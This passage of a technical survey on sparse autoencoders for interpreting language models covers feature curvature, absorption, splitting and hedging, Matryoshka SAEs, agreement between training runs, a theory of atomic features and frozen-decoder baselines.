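The floor may explain why curvature predicts the scaling exponent in Gemma but not in the artificial data. If part of the error does not fall, a simple power law fitted to the total error gives a smaller exponent. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, fits without a floor gave exponents that fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased. Fits with a floor gave 0.38 to 0.40 at all three.

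Zaher and colleagues also argue that curvature would leave some error even in an infinitely large dictionary, because any sum of k directions lies in a flat subspace. As with the GPT-4 floor, this isn't strictly true, because an unlimited dictionary can reconstruct any activation with a single latent. But a curved manifold can make the error decline so slowly that it looks like a floor. If an SAE interpolates between neighbouring directions, their spacing shrinks as n^(−1/q), and the squared error scales as the squared curvature times n^(−4/q). With q = 16, a dictionary 16 times as large would only halve the error. This rough estimate assumes closely spaced directions, but in it dimension and curvature affect the error as they did in the experiment, without a true floor.

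### Variation spread over many directions

Some variation may have no useful low-dimensional shape. For example, the same line of reasoning can be worded in many ways, and the activations might differ slightly along hundreds of directions from one wording to the next. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem about what an L1 penalty does to such variation.

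In their model, an activation has a strong component of size a along one direction, which represents a reliable cue such as the word "wait". It also has a Gaussian component with an average squared length of b², spread evenly over q other directions. The dictionary contains all q + 1 perpendicular directions, so it can reconstruct the activation exactly. As before, the L1 penalty shrinks each coefficient by λ/2, and coefficients smaller than that become zero.

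Each of the q dense coefficients has a standard deviation of b/√q, so the threshold equals u = λ√q/(2b) standard deviations. The theorem states that the average squared length that survives in the dense part is at most

b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2)/u.

As q grows, the dense part becomes weaker in each direction, and the penalty removes almost all of it. Suppose a and b are both 1, so the cue and the dense part contribute equally to the average squared length of the activation. With λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared length. The dense part keeps about 15% when q = 100 and about 1% when q = 400. The bound is looser than these exact values, at 48% and 5% respectively.

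The dictionary and coefficients in this result are already the best ones for this penalty, so neither a poor encoder nor missing features causes the loss. Ma and colleagues use the theorem as motivation and do not claim that it describes full SAE training. The theorem also does not imply that SAEs discard everything active on many tokens. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues found occupied relatively few directions, and strong variation in a few directions can pass the threshold.

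Ma and colleagues then examined latents that seemed to detect reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated it into ordinary text, and 45 to 90% of the latents responded at least weakly. For 248 of the rest, they used a language model to try to write ordinary text that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the latents met their strict definition of a reasoning feature.

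This fits the theorem, since a word is an easier cue to retain than a varied process. But the experiment did not measure whether the activations contained a dense reasoning component or whether the SAE had removed it. The selection method also favours words that are common in reasoning and rare on web pages, and the network may have no single feature for reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be distributed over many latents.

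### From one token to the next

A standard SAE computes each token's coefficients separately, although neighbouring tokens share much of their context. To measure what this leaves out, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 20 on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

After a latent became active, activations at later tokens kept an unusually large component along its direction. This component faded more slowly in real documents than in text spliced together from sentences of different documents. Knowing which latents had been active earlier also helped reconstruct a later token's activation. This improvement shrank as the distance between the tokens grew, and it disappeared when the earlier coefficients came from the spliced text.

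Luo and colleagues therefore gave each latent a memory,

h_t = p h_(t−1) + (1 − p) a_t,

where a_t is the usual sparse coefficient at token t, h_t is the coefficient that the decoder uses, and the SAE learns a value of p for each latent. With p = 0.9, an earlier contribution halves after about 7 tokens, and with p = 0.99 it halves after about 69. Most latents learned short memories and a small number learned long ones. A linear classifier using the slowest latents predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as one using latents chosen with the help of subject labels.

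Reconstruction was competitive with standard SAEs but not clearly better. The memory keeps old coefficients above zero, so the decoder uses more than 20 latents per token. When Luo and colleagues restricted it to 20, the error stayed within the range of standard SAEs. Earlier coefficients may help simply because a limit of 20 forces an SAE to leave out features that are still present. In either case, the sparse sum can still describe each activation, but it omits how coefficients at different tokens depend on one another, which matters if we want to follow a topic or a task through a document.

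### Is a curve of many directions still a sparse sum?

One defence of the sparse-sum model is to treat a curve as many features with similar directions, since the formula doesn't require features to be perpendicular or unrelated. On the circle, 32 directions with one active at a time give an average error of 0.3%. For the days of the week, seven directions reconstruct the seven points exactly with one active latent each. The dot products between these directions show which days are neighbours, so the dictionary also preserves the circular arrangement. Engels, Michaud and colleagues used this kind of similarity to find groups of related latents.

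Olah and Jermyn (2024) defend linearity more broadly in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* They argue that a representation is linear if its features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling, a definition that allows a feature to have several dimensions. This view keeps the sum over features but replaces some single directions with subspaces, so the remaining dispute is whether single directions are the right units.

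The two views make different predictions about activations that lie between two days. If the days are seven separate features, later layers should treat a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday either as a mixture of the two or as one of them. If later layers calculate with the angle, moving the input by half a day should move the representation of the answer by half a day. The model's final output is a poor test because it must switch from one day's name to another under either view. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked at phrases such as "very early on Monday" in Mistral 7B and found positions between the days, which favours a continuous circle. Evidence that later calculations also change continuously would be stronger.

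A plane cannot keep seven days separate if any combination of them may occur at once. When the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the sum of the Monday and Thursday directions points exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as long as the vector for a single day. Adding about a quarter of the Tuesday vector to about a quarter of the Wednesday vector gives the same point. If a network can distinguish "Monday and Thursday" from this weak mixture using the activation at a single token, it must store information about the days outside the plane. A network that stores only one day at a time does not have this problem.

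Training larger dictionaries should also help to distinguish the views. With seven separate features, the number of latents for days should settle near seven. If the property varies continuously, the number should keep growing, the gaps between neighboring directions should narrow, and different training runs should place the directions at different angles within the same plane. GPT-2's 9 latents for days are close to seven, but one SAE can't show how the number changes with dictionary size. A larger SAE could also add latents for other reasons, such as specific uses of a word, so researchers would have to check that the new latents divide the circle more finely.

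## Features that occur together or inside one another

Curved features are hard for an SAE because single directions represent them poorly. But an SAE can also learn the wrong dictionary when every property has its own direction and every activation is exactly a sparse sum of those directions, if the features depend on one another. Nearly all features in language do, and many are nested. For example, every dog is an animal, and every occurrence of the word "short" is a word that starts with S.

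### Animals and dogs

Suppose a network represents "animal" with the direction p and "dog" with the direction c, where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. Ignoring whatever is specific to cats, a text about a cat gives the activation x = p, and a text about a dog gives x = p + c. With the true dictionary, which contains p and c, reconstructing the dog activation takes two active latents, whose coefficients add up to 2. If the dictionary contains p and the merged direction (p + c)/√2 instead, it takes only one latent, with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the wrong one, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their coefficients.

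An ordinary encoder can compute this code in one step. The animal latent outputs ReLU((p − c) · x), which is 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog, so it is inactive on every dog even though its decoder direction is correct. The dog latent activates on the right texts, but its decoder direction is 45° away from c.

In *feature absorption*, a specific latent takes over the direction of a more general feature, and the general latent doesn't activate on inputs where the specific one does. In *feature splitting*, several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller dictionary. If every kind of animal gets its own latent that also includes the animal direction, a general animal latent has nothing left to respond to. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.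 *Feature hedging* happens when the dictionary is too small to give "animal" and "dog" a latent each, and the single latent tilts from the animal direction towards the dog direction.

Splitting is often harmless, since people can still recognise the pieces. Absorption is more misleading, because a latent might appear to represent "US cities" in every example a researcher inspects and still fail to activate on New York and Detroit.

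Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that it lowers the SAE's loss. They vary absorption gradually from none (δ = 0) to full (δ = 1) and show that the sum of coefficients falls throughout. Their proof lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, which by itself shrinks the coefficient, but the result doesn't depend on this. With directions of length 1, the sum for a dog is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41.

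They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature, as in the example. A BatchTopK SAE did the same on data with 12 features, even without an L1 penalty.

A direction that merges parent and child fixes the ratio between their strengths. When those strengths varied, the SAE used the parent latent as a correction. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent output 0.22 instead of 1, and when the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the latent did not activate. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A weaker form appeared even when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent.

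### The first-letter test

Testing for absorption in a real network requires a general feature whose true value is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations as a reference, then looked for the latents in the public Gemma Scope SAEs that best matched each probe. No SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did.

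In one SAE at layer 3, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A second latent, for variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent normally would. Setting this coefficient to zero sharply reduced Gemma's preference for the letter S. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, so the network was using the absorbed component to spell.

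The absorption rate is the fraction of words the probe classifies correctly that show absorption. A word counts if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the network's answer, with a direction that overlaps with the probe's. The rate misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together, so it probably underestimates the problem.

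Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied greatly between letters. Letter latents in very sparse SAEs tended to be right when active but miss many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss few words but often activate on the wrong ones. The absorption metric stops working after layer 17, because by then the network has copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, but unlike the original metric, it doesn't test whether the network uses that contribution.

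A latent can miss a word for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined Indonesian verbs with the prefixes ber- and meN- for which the probe found the first letter but the main latent did not activate. The network encoded the first letter of these verbs weakly, so only 1 of 84 ber- verbs and 6 of 243 meN- verbs met the test for absorption. The paper also found that absorbing latents usually respond to some words with other first letters, so they overlap with the general latent instead of lying inside it. This is evidence against a strict parent–child account, but it fits the artificial data in which a child that sometimes occurred without its parent still partly absorbed it.

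### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that shrinking the dictionary introduces a different error. Suppose there is only one latent, and a fifth of all animals are dogs. As in the earlier example where k was too small, tilting the latent from p towards c loses a little accuracy on other animals and gains more on dogs. A tilt of about 13° minimises the average squared error, reducing it to 0.15 from 0.20 for the correct direction p. At that tilt, the c component is 0.24 times the p component. An SAE trained on data with these proportions learned a ratio of about a quarter.

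A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as an untilted one. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent again had a negative component. When the features were positively correlated but not nested, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented hedging. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in the correlated cases, so the problem was having too few latents.

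To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both versions on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, they should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents' directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same figure for random directions. Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, the result was much higher for those with 4,096 or fewer, but it never reached zero. The random baseline is probably too lenient, because learned directions lie mostly where activations vary most, and any further training would tend to move old latents there too.

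In an SAE with 8,192 latents, one added latent responded to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the added latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files.

A general direction can also replace several specific ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) calls this absorption as well, although here the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear. Suppose k children of one parent are active at once, each adds a component of squared length α² that the shared direction can't represent, and every active latent incurs a penalty of λ. Coding the children separately gives a loss of kλ, while using one shared latent gives λ plus an error of kα². The shared latent therefore has the lower loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1). This threshold is 2α² for two children and approaches α² as k grows. With one active child, there is no threshold,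 because separate coding already uses only one latent.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The animal example compares two particular dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever process generated the data. The theory assumes an L1 penalty and the best possible non-negative coefficients, so it ignores the limits of a one-step encoder. For any two latents i and j, one condition is

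1 − f_i · f_j ≤ (largest a_j while a_i = 0) / (average a_j).

Latent j could take over a small part of latent i's contribution to the reconstruction. If we add εf_i to f_j and subtract εa_j from a_i, the reconstruction stays the same. After we rescale f_j to length 1, the average sum of coefficients is lower by ε(1 − f_i · f_j) times the average a_j. But a_i would become negative on any input where j is active and i is not. We can prevent this by raising a_i by the same amount on every input and adjusting the offset b to compensate, which raises the sum by ε times the largest a_j among inputs where i is inactive. The dictionary is stable only if this increase is at least as large as the reduction.

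Dogs never occur without animals, so when i is "animal" and j is "dog", the right-hand side is zero and the condition requires the two directions to be identical. An optimal latent therefore can't be active only when a different latent is active. Splitting and absorption both remove the violation by making the latents mutually exclusive. After absorption, the animal latent stands for "any animal without its own latent", which Dorrell treats as one more category in a split. A missing parent latent is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the parent feature.

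Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a single example with the dog feature but not the animal feature can be enough to pass. In the data from *A is for Absorption* where the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the true features pass the test, but the trained SAE still learned partial absorption.

A second condition concerns features missing from the dictionary. If there is a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This is hedging, and it can occur in a dictionary of any size. Even an optimal dictionary can leave an ordinary sparse feature entirely in the residual if the feature varies widely enough while each latent is inactive. A higher sparsity penalty makes this condition easier to meet.

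Dorrell also explains the opposed pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found. Suppose the data vary along a single line. The offset b that minimises the sum of coefficients is then the median, because the median minimises the total distance to the data. If more than half the inputs share the lowest value, the median is that value, and one latent pointing away from it is enough. Otherwise there are inputs on both sides of the median, which require two opposite latents, each active at most half the time. This result holds when the penalty is small. It doesn't undermine Sun and colleagues' evidence that the subspace is real, but it does mean that the method produces the division into two latents.

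In a wide enough dictionary, the argument about dogs applies to every input. If an input activates two latents in different directions, a single latent pointing at it needs a smaller coefficient than the other two combined. With no limit on size, the optimal dictionary therefore has a separate direction for each *ray* of data (a half-line starting at b). Inputs within a distance λ of b need no latent if the penalty is 2λ per unit of coefficient, as in Dorrell's formula. The resulting dictionary is close to the list-of-data dictionary from the first section, except that inputs on the same ray share an entry. We can infer little from this about dictionaries of the sizes people can train, and the next section covers a prediction that parent features return in very large ones.

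### Moving away from the training data

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. On about 65,000 tokens of similar text, none of 14 million pairs of frequently active latents violated the condition. Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers.

| Layer | Fraction of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
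|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (trained here) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

The violations show that the condition can fail, but the test is very lenient. At layer 10, the SAE reconstructs activations worse than a constant would, yet only three pairs violate the condition. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 violations involve the same parent latent.

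No violating pairs appeared on English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Certain latents respond to foreign words inside English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia such a latent is active almost everywhere, so latents for ordinary grammar are active only when it is. In English text, the grammar latents were almost always active without it. The hierarchy is therefore absent from the training data and appears only because the SAE is applied to unfamiliar text. Anyone who uses an SAE to monitor a network on new material could mistake this hierarchy for a property of the network.

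### Matryoshka SAEs

If the loss is lower when the animal latent is inactive on dogs, one remedy is to change the loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next adds more, and the largest uses all of them. Each must reconstruct the activation by itself, and training minimises the sum of their losses.

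In the animal example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the animal latent, the outer dictionary contains both latents, and each dictionary has a penalty of λ times the sum of its coefficients. With separate directions, the inner dictionary fails to reconstruct c on a dog input, and the total loss for that input is 1 + 3λ. With absorption, the inner dictionary outputs nothing on a dog input, and the total is 2 + 1.41λ. Separate directions give the lower loss when λ is below about 0.63, whereas in a standard SAE absorption gives the lower loss at any positive λ.

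The forum post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* reports that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations of Gemma 2 2B less accurately than BatchTopK SAEs did, though the effect on the language model's loss was similar. It also reports much less absorption and splitting, and latents that were better for erasing a chosen concept. Two Matryoshka versions had 20% and 32% more error than a standard SAE on Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, where no feature was nested in another, and they recovered the true directions hardly any better.

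The inner dictionaries are also small, which causes hedging. In the example, training a dictionary with one latent would tilt that latent 13° away from p. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that, in the encoder, hedging adds part of "dog" to the animal latent and absorption subtracts it. They give the inner losses less weight so that the two errors cancel. On artificial data with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

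They then trained SAEs with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. Giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including finding labelled properties with a few latents, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights on the inner dictionaries worked better on a test of removing spurious concepts, which they could not explain. They also show that one weight cannot always cancel both errors for every feature, because the weight needed depends on how often each child occurs with its parent.

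Other repairs change the order in which latents enter the sum. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs extend the nesting to individual latents, but on Gemma 2 2B they reconstructed slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs, and their directions were less consistent between runs on average. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit as the encoder. A more accurate encoder cannot solve the problem by itself, because Dorrell's conditions assume the best possible coefficients. Matching pursuit would also select the merged dog direction first if the dictionary contained it, because that direction's dot product with p + c is 1.41, compared with 1 for p.

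## Whether the learned features belong to the network or to the method

Training an SAE can favor a wrong dictionary, so we need a way to tell which latents reflect the network when its true features are unknown. One test is to train several dictionaries independently and check whether the same latents recur, since a real feature should not depend on the random starting values. Another is to compare a trained SAE with one whose directions or encoder stay fixed at random values. If the random version scores as well on some test, a good score on that test is not evidence of learning.

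### Agreement between training runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found the same effect at several layers of three language models, on two data sets and with several types of SAE. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

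ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. In the planted-feature test by Tang and colleagues, TopK SAEs ranked higher. The two tests used different data, but together they suggest we shouldn't choose an SAE design by agreement between seeds alone.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents, those likely to recur, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the network's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular words. Their directions differed between runs but lay in subspaces that did recur, much like the rotated latents in the section on learning the directions.

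Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordered SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs were less consistent between seeds overall than Matryoshka SAEs, but more consistent over roughly the first thousand of their 4,096 latents, which matter most for reconstruction.

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, while others improved it when added, so it must have been missing information. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the directions of another SAE to find a sparse dictionary for them. Latents in a large SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one.

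Missing latents are not evidence against true features, since a small dictionary has to leave some out. The decompositions are a stronger objection, because a true feature should not be a sum of others, but they don't settle the question. The merged dog direction from the previous section splits into "animal" and "dog", and it is a real mixture of the two. But 32 directions on a circle can also be split into sums of just three, and we can't infer from this which of them the network uses.

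Low agreement between seeds is ambiguous for a related reason. If a network had ten million features, two runs with 131,072 latents each could learn nothing but true features and still share few of them. To interpret the 30%, we need to know which features a dictionary too small to hold them all should find.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose an answer. They postulate that every activation is exactly a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M directions, called *atoms*. They also require the dictionary to satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which keeps the activations from different K-term codes apart.

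Their first theorem covers any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly. Such a dictionary needs at least K terms per activation. If it has exactly M directions and uses K terms per activation, it must be the atomic dictionary, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K terms for some activations.

A small example shows why the limit is 2K. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each activation contains only one of them, so K = 1. The two axes can reproduce every activation, but the third atom then takes two terms.

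The hard part of the proof is showing that a rival with fewer than 2K terms needs at least M directions. Each atom is a sum of some of the rival's directions. Small groups of atoms are independent, so any group of up to 2K atoms uses at least as many directions as it has members. Any K atoms can occur together, so those K atoms use at most 2K − 1 directions in total. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts are enough to assign a different direction to every atom in the dictionary. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and then verified them in Lean.

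The theorem also requires "richness", which means that for every choice of K atoms, the activations built from them must not fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. Any finite set of activations lies on finitely many lines, so when K is 2 or more, only an infinite set of inputs can meet this condition exactly, which is a normal idealisation. The requirement that every combination occur is more troubling, because text about a dog is always also about an animal, so combinations that include "dog" but not "animal" never occur. The theorem also does not rule out alternative decompositions with more than M directions and at least K terms, and nobody knows M for a real network.

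### What a small dictionary should find

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, concerns dictionaries with m directions, where m is smaller than M. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all atoms except the m most common. The theorem states that the dictionary contains a direction close to atom i, and a latent active on nearly the same inputs, whenever

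p_i ≥ C T(m).

As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the condition covers more atoms, starting with the most common. A small dictionary should therefore contain the common atoms, and larger ones should keep them and add rarer ones. A small dictionary should not use its few directions for frequent combinations of atoms, because a single direction for "tree beside a pavement" is of little use for representing a tree in a field.

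This theorem requires only that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the strengths vary freely. Not every combination of atoms has to occur. But every input must contain exactly K atoms, and the dictionary must use the same K and have an error within a constant factor of the best possible. The theorem does not show that training reaches such a dictionary.

The constant C doesn't depend on m or M, but it grows extremely fast with K. For K = 32, the proof's formulas make it larger than 10^3,000, even with the most favourable values for everything else, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any dictionary anyone could train. It describes the limit in which the remaining atoms are vanishingly rare. Peng and colleagues say that the guarantee is fairly weak and that SAEs in their simulations recovered far more atoms. The support for the principle at practical sizes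 therefore comes from experiments.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors, raising k from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the threshold that Paulo and Belrose used.

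| Latents | Matched in a second run, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs therefore had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues compared latents by the inputs that activated them rather than by their directions, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Common latents were more likely to persist. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

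In the smallest SAE, at least 167 of the 512 latents, or nearly a third, reappeared in a second run but were missing from one or more of the larger dictionaries. We would expect this if a dictionary that is too small always forms the same mixtures of features. Agreement between seeds therefore can't distinguish such mixtures from true features, though comparing dictionaries of different sizes can.

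Peng and colleagues next compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% and typically 1% for principal components. The range for SAEs includes pairs in which one collection contained the other, so the higher values are less surprising. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because they must be perpendicular and small changes in the data can rotate components that have similar variances. Still, SAEs trained on disjoint collections shared a substantial number of directions, so the dictionary does not depend entirely on the choice of training text.

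### Do parent features return?

The third test concerns nested features. Absorption and splitting make a general latent disappear as the dictionary grows. But Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle in which a large enough dictionary has separate latents for parent and child features. This seems to contradict Dorrell's result that an optimal latent can't be active only when another latent is.

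The two results depend on different assumptions. Dorrell penalises the sum of the coefficients, so merging "animal" and "dog" reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents and allow enough of them for both features. They also assume that a child feature ("dog") is sometimes stronger than its parent ("animal"). Absorption replaces the animal coefficient with the strength of "animal" minus the strength of "dog", so the coefficient would have to be negative whenever "dog" is stronger.

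Their guarantee covers which inputs activate each latent, but not the latents' directions. If p is the direction for "animal" and c is the direction for "dog", the activation p + c also equals 2p + (c − p). A dictionary with the directions p and c − p, suitably rescaled, activates its latents on exactly the right inputs. But steering a network with its dog latent would also reduce "animal".

For the experiment, Peng and colleagues used the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that identified it best on one half of the data and measured the F1 score on the other half. Average scores at every level were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. No SAE detected a city's continent reliably unless the text asked which continent the city was in.

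The latents for words starting with "a" changed with SAE size as predicted. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on 88 to 100% of words beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the best general latent was active on all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39% of the other three groups, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent was again active on 93 to 100% of each group, and the SAE still had the specific latents.

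However, k also rose from 32 to 128 between these SAEs. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the higher k, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warnings about low L0. If so, enlarging the dictionary alone won't restore the parent. A larger dictionary also offers more latents to choose from, which could raise the best score for any category even if the dictionary were no more accurate.

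### From embeddings to internal layers

These results may not apply to the layers inside a language model. An embedding summarises a whole text, and training makes the embeddings of related texts similar. An internal activation describes one token in context and also carries information that later layers need, such as the token's position. Structure such as the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found may be much less important in an embedding.

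The postulate also requires an exact sum, which the evidence from internal layers does not support. SAEs on language models leave a residual that larger dictionaries only partly remove. The theory might still hold approximately, with the atoms describing most of the activation, but the current theorems do not cover that case.

The 30% agreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found need not conflict with the theory. Agreement in the Gemini SAEs had already fallen to 54.5% at 32,768 latents, the largest size in the published comparison. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next.

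### A test with 3,200 planted features

Synthetic data let researchers compare learned features directly with the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them, although they explained 67 to 73% of the variance. The BatchTopK SAE, mentioned in the first section, found only 3. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of features used for each activation leaves training less room to find alternatives.

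In a more realistic version, some features were present in about 6% of activations and others in only 1 in 300,000. Explained variance was about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The 71% is a modest score for 20 active latents in 100 dimensions. Keeping the 20 largest of 100 independent Gaussian coordinates explains 65% of their variance, by the formula for noise in the section on sparsity and accuracy. An SAE that used only the coordinate axes, with one latent for each sign, would therefore score almost as well as the three SAEs that failed when all features were equally common. The experiment still shows that training can miss the true features when everything is set correctly. But it is weak evidence that a dictionary can fit well and be wrong, because the fit was not good for such a high L0.

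The 7 to 9% is a share of features, and the share of occurrences may be much higher. Because the frequencies were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If each SAE found the most common features first, the dictionaries of the three weaker SAEs each contained 10 to 12 of the 20 features in an average activation, and TopK's contained nearly all 20.

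The planted features were independent, unlike those in language. TopK again did best on a benchmark with correlated features. The average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.83 at k = 100 for TopK, compared with 0.32 and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines that limit what an SAE can learn:

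- In the *frozen decoder* SAE, the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the offset learn.
- In the *frozen encoder* SAE, the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents. In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and the trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test swaps latent values between two inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with French. Its score averages success at changing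 the chosen fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
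| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

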